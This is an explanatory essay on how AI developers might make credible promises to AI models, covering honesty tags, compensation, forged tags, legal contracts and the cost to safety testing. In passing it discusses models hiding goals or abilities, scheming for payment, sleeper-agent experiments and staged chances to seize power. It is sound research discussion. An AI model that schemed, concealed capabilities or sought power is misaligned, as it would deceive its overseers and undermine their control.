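- No law forbids people to defraud an AI system, and few social norms discourage it.
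- The developer has selected, in one way or another, everything the model has ever seen.

Suppose a developer makes a model 10 genuine offers and 990 fake ones as tests, and the model can't tell them apart. Each offer then has a 1% chance of being genuine. If accepting an offer sets the model's goals back by 10 units, the promised reward has to be worth more than 1,000 units to justify the risk. If the developer could mark its genuine offers so that only one fake also carried the mark, a marked offer would have a 91% chance of being genuine, and a reward worth just over 11 units would be enough.

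### Inside the tags

Forethought proposes a mark of this kind as part of an honesty policy, a public statement of when a developer commits to not deceiving its AI systems. Its draft policy reserves a pair of markers, called honesty tags, for statements that a model particularly needs to trust. The developer promises not to lie or intentionally deceive in anything it places between the tags.

Only designated administrators could use the tags. The developer would remove the tags, and strings that resemble them, from anything customers or its internal tools send to a model. It would train its models to tell the real tags from near copies with different spacing or capitals, and would promise never to exploit a model's confusion about which tags are real. Staff would log every use they knew of, authorised or not. A compliance officer would review the logs and publish a report each quarter, and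 the developer would promise not to retaliate against whistleblowers.

The central promise, as worded, covers honesty but not truthfulness. A manager could sincerely tell a model that it will get computing time next year, and the company could later cancel the plan without having lied. A developer that wanted to make deals would need to treat its own broken promises as falsehoods, just as Evans and colleagues would treat broken promises by AI systems.

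### Outside the tags

Forethought wants models not to treat missing tags as significant evidence of deception, because developers would use the tags rarely and most honest statements would have none. This makes sense for ordinary conversation but less so for offers. If the developer in the example tagged nine of its ten genuine offers, only one of the 991 untagged offers would be genuine. A model would then have good reason to ignore untagged offers, so the developer would have to remember to tag every genuine one.

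The developer would also accept some limits on what it says without tags. It would make sure the models its customers use know the policy and take it into account when they judge an offer. Researchers sometimes need other versions, such as a model that thinks a different company made it or doesn't know it is an AI. Because the policy can't warn such a model, the developer would promise not to make deceptive offers of cooperation to it.

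| Situation | What the developer promises |
|---|---|
| Tagged statement | No lies or intentional deception |
| Untagged statement to a model that knows the policy | No general promise, so tests may include false offers |
| Untagged statement to a model that doesn't know the policy | No deceptive offers of cooperation |
| Model that has to behave safely whatever anyone tells it | Testers may use false offers, and false tagged statements if the developer can't filter out the tags |

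In the last case, the developer would first have to train the model not to expect tagged statements to be true. The policy also has an exception for the text that models learn from at the start of training. Some of that text will quote the tags alongside false statements, for instance in online arguments about the policy, and removing those passages would distort models' picture of what people think of the policy.

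Forethought suggests only a provisional statement about compensation. The developer would say that it intends to compensate AI systems that were harmed by helping it, especially if it had deceived them, as long as this didn't significantly harm its other interests. To keep that possible, it would save the weights (the numbers that training produces) of every deployed model, unless the model asked it not to. It would also save the prompts from tests in which it deceived a model.

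### How a model might come to believe the policy

A model can learn about the policy only from material that reaches it through its developer. Forethought proposes adopting the policy early and leaving so much evidence that it would be difficult to fake. People would discuss the policy online, and later models would learn from those discussions. The developer would add its own logs, staff messages and code to the training data and promise not to remove examples of violations. A capable model might then recognise that thousands of people had really argued about the policy over several years.

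Forethought accepts that a developer could fake this evidence, and Anthropic has already published research on giving models false beliefs by training them on invented documents. Faking years of convincing public argument in a model's training data would be much harder than inventing a few documents, but nobody knows how well models can tell the difference.

Forethought hasn't decided whether developers should publish the tags themselves. Publishing them would give models more evidence that the policy is real, but would also make the tags easier to forge. A developer could instead keep the tags secret and publish a hash, a string that anyone with the tags can compute but that doesn't reveal them. However, a model would need an outside tool to check the hash, and the developer could tamper with that tool.

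### Finnveden's three proposals

Forethought's draft develops ideas from Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, by Lukas Finnveden, an analyst there. He proposed that developers reserve an "honesty string" and be honest throughout any conversation in which it appears. Forethought's tags instead cover only the text between them, so a model can see which statements the developer stands behind.

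Finnveden also thinks developers should never fake the kinds of deals they may one day need to make honestly, such as paying a model to reveal its goals or to stop hiding its abilities. Unlike Forethought, he would apply this rule even to models that know the policy. He thinks one experiment on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave in response to a hidden trigger, broke the rule. The researchers put a model in a situation much like a genuine negotiation and did nothing for it when it confessed.

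He would still allow developers to teach models false information about weapons, mislead them about security measures, and stage opportunities for them to seize power. He thinks a developer could avoid deception and keep most of the benefit by telling a model that some of what it has learned on these subjects is false, without saying which parts.

His third proposal is broader than Forethought's provisional statement. If a developer learned that a model had done something it reasonably believed would help people but harm its own interests, the developer would try to share enough of the benefit that the model had no reason to regret it. A model that believed this could accept a doubtful offer as though it were genuine, because it would get compensation if the offer was a lie, but it would have to trust the promise of compensation.

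The developer also has to decide how large the payment should be. Suppose a model's help has a 1% chance of preventing a loss of 1,000. The developer could pay up to 10 every time a model gives such help, or up to 1,000 only when the help prevents the loss. Finnveden thinks payments should depend at least partly on the help's expected value, because many small payments are easier to afford than a rare, enormous one.

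### Large promises

Without enforcement, a developer may keep small promises and break large ones. Suppose that being caught breaking a promise would do the developer damage worth 100, through lost trust and bad publicity, and that the chance of being caught is one in two. The expected damage is 50, so a developer with no other reason to keep its promises will keep only those that cost less than that. A model owed 20 can expect payment, but a model owed 500 can't, even if the developer has kept a hundred small promises.

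*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests that a generous offer can partly make up for doubts about whether people will keep it. But a more generous promise is also more tempting to break, so in the example, raising the offer from 40 to 60 would make it worthless.

Forethought mentions that a developer could sign a contract to pay penalties for violating the policy. *A taxonomy of barriers* recommends looking for deals that both sides can complete soon and check. For example, a developer could immediately exchange computing time for evidence that it can examine on the spot. Finnveden adds that people who think it wrong to betray an AI system would have a moral reason to keep their word. He accepts that compensation needs a limit, and doubts that deals would help much with a model that had a very good chance of seizing power.

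### Forged tags and broken promises

A single misuse does not make the tags worthless, since one forgery among eleven tagged offers did little harm in the earlier example. But if people try to insert the tags 100,000 times and the filter misses one attempt in a thousand, 100 forged offers get through alongside the 10 genuine ones. A tagged offer is then genuine only 9% of the time, and the payment has to exceed 110. Reserving the tags for rare use makes this worse, because forgeries then make up a larger share of tagged offers.

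A deliberate lie by the developer would do more damage than a forgery, because it would show that the developer was willing to break the policy. Forethought therefore wants developers to avoid commitments they may later regret. If a developer does violate the policy, publishing the violation and leaving it in the training data would at least let later models judge how often violations happen.

### New staff and new owners

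A model may outlast the people who made a promise to it, or the company may change hands. Forethought recommends that a real policy state how firmly the developer commits to each part and how it can change the parts that aren't fixed, though the draft doesn't do this.

The law could make some promises to AI systems harder to break, even though AI systems can't sue. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) suggests that a developer sign a contract with people the model trusts, who could sue if the developer didn't pay. The model would have to trust these people, because no court would enforce their promise to pass the benefit on to it, but it wouldn't have to trust the developer or expect judges to recognise rights for AI systems.

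AI developers cannot guarantee some promises because they cannot bind future governments, and officials might object strongly to a private company bargaining with a dangerous model. This is another reason to prefer small deals that both sides can finish quickly.

### The cost to testing

Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* (2026) compares the problem of fake scenarios to the boy who cried wolf, but points out that developers would lose many training and testing methods if they stopped lying to models altogether. Even a narrower policy has drawbacks. A model that always keeps the policy in mind may be quicker to suspect a test and may mention the policy when a customer has asked about something else. Outside researchers could also find it harder to run experiments in which they pose as the developer.

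Finnveden thinks these costs are acceptable, because researchers could still test how models respond to fake chances to seize power. If researchers learn nothing from those tests, he would rather try honest deals than use up the same methods on fake ones. Forethought suggests giving safety researchers access to a different version of the model if the policy gets in their way. Both replies seem reasonable, though they depend on developers being able to tell which experiments look too much like a genuine deal. Finnveden admits that his criterion is vague and that he couldn't find a more precise one.

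### Whether models have anything to gain

A deal with an AI model can't work if the model wants nothing, and nobody knows whether current models want anything. For a deal to work, *A taxonomy of barriers* requires only that a model behave better when people offer it a deal and that it respond to whether they keep their side. Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood Research, similarly told Transformer that it doesn't matter whether a model has inner experiences.

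The evidence that payment changes behaviour is weak. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare, gave Claude 3 Opus, an older model, the chance to object to a task instead of misleading them about it. In some versions they also promised to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers did donate $4,000. But the money had no more effect than a chance to put its objection to Fish, which suggests that an offer to listen can change what a model does.

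Finnveden praises the researchers for keeping their word, but notes that the prompt still misdescribed Anthropic's training. He suggests that similar experiments include a disclaimer telling the model that other information may be false but the specific commitments will hold.

Payment could also backfire, because a model that expects $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming has a reason to scheme and keep the evidence. It is also unclear who a deal is with, since an agreement with Claude in one conversation may not bind its copies in others.

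Credible statements could be useful even if models turn out to have no interests. For example, a developer could use the tags to tell an agent that the computer it is about to alter belongs to a real hospital and isn't part of a simulation.

### Promises written as programs

People could write some promises as programs for a model to read, instead of asking it to take their word. Three cases, drafted with Claude's help, illustrate this.

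In one scenario, a developer tells a model that the limits on its internet access and the requirement for human approval of every action are temporary. The model can infer that the people who say this will move to other jobs within a few years, and that their successors may have little reason to risk lifting the limits. So the developer writes a program that specifies when each restriction should end and raises a public alarm if the conditions are met but the restriction stays in place. The program might, for example, drop the approval requirement after 10,000 actions without a serious violation.

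In another case, a model knows that its developer has studied how to plant false beliefs. The developer therefore sets up a channel in which every item has a signed history listing which instrument recorded the data, which software processed it and who handled it at each stage.

In the remaining case, a developer tells a model that all its copies work under the same terms, but the model can't see how the developer treats the others. The developer gives the model a program specifying how the system creates copies and what information and instructions each receives, so any unequal treatment is detectable.

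A model can learn what such a program does by reading it, but the promise also depends on the context in which people use the program. A public alarm can't make anyone lift a restriction, and someone still has to decide which violations are serious. A signed history can show who recorded a statement but not whether it is true, and the model may have to check the signatures with tools that the developer controls. A developer that wanted to treat one copy differently could run it outside the program. Special hardware might help prove which program is running, but researchers haven't yet solved this problem.

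People can also override any program if enough of them agree to, as Ethereum's users did after the theft from the DAO. But a program can raise the number of people who have to cooperate to break a promise. A model has more reason to rely on an agreement that only several heads of state could cancel together than on one a single employee could cancel.

### What developers have promised

By late 2026, no developer appears to have adopted an honesty policy of the kind Forethought describes. Anthropic has come closest with Claude's constitution. Mor, Abend and colleagues note in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that the constitution's primary audience is Claude.

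In the constitution, Anthropic commits to telling Claude what it needs to know about its situation, explaining Anthropic's reasoning, and asking for Claude's views on major decisions that might affect it. Anthropic also says it cares about being honest with Claude but is still working out how to balance this against the need to test Claude in artificial scenarios. For now, it hopes "to find ways to help Claude trust us when it counts", but these passages don't establish which statements a model can rely on.

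Anthropic's firmest commitments are easier to check. It has promised that, for as long as the company exists, it will keep the weights of every model it has deployed or used significantly internally, except in extreme cases such as a legal order to delete them. It has also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to record any preferences the model has about future models, but it hasn't promised to act on those preferences. Saved weights would let a developer compensate a model later. Forethought also proposes that developers keep the prompts from deceptive tests, because the weights alone don't show what a developer told the model.

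### Trained trust and justified trust

A developer could train a model to say that it trusts the tags, so its saying so would show very little. Researchers could learn more by offering the model deals, some with the real tags, some with near copies and some with no tags, and honouring every deal it accepted. If the model accepted 90% of the offers with the real tags and 20% of the others, they would know that it recognised the tags and acted on them.

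Training could produce this pattern too, so researchers would also need to find out whether the model's trust depends on evidence. If a quarterly report disclosed that the developer had broken a tagged promise, a model that read the report should accept fewer tagged offers afterwards. If it still accepted 90%, it would probably have learned to obey the tags whatever the developer did. Researchers couldn't fake such a report without deceiving the model about the policy. But they could give it real records of companies' past promises, leave out the outcomes, and see whether it could predict which companies had kept their word.

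The developer would also have to deserve the trust. Independent auditors could check its logs against its payments. By the same calculation as for the AI witness, a perfect record on 60 tagged promises would rule out only a rate of broken promises above about one in 20, and only for similar promises. A record of 60 donations of $4,000 would be weak evidence that the developer would keep a promise worth a billion dollars.
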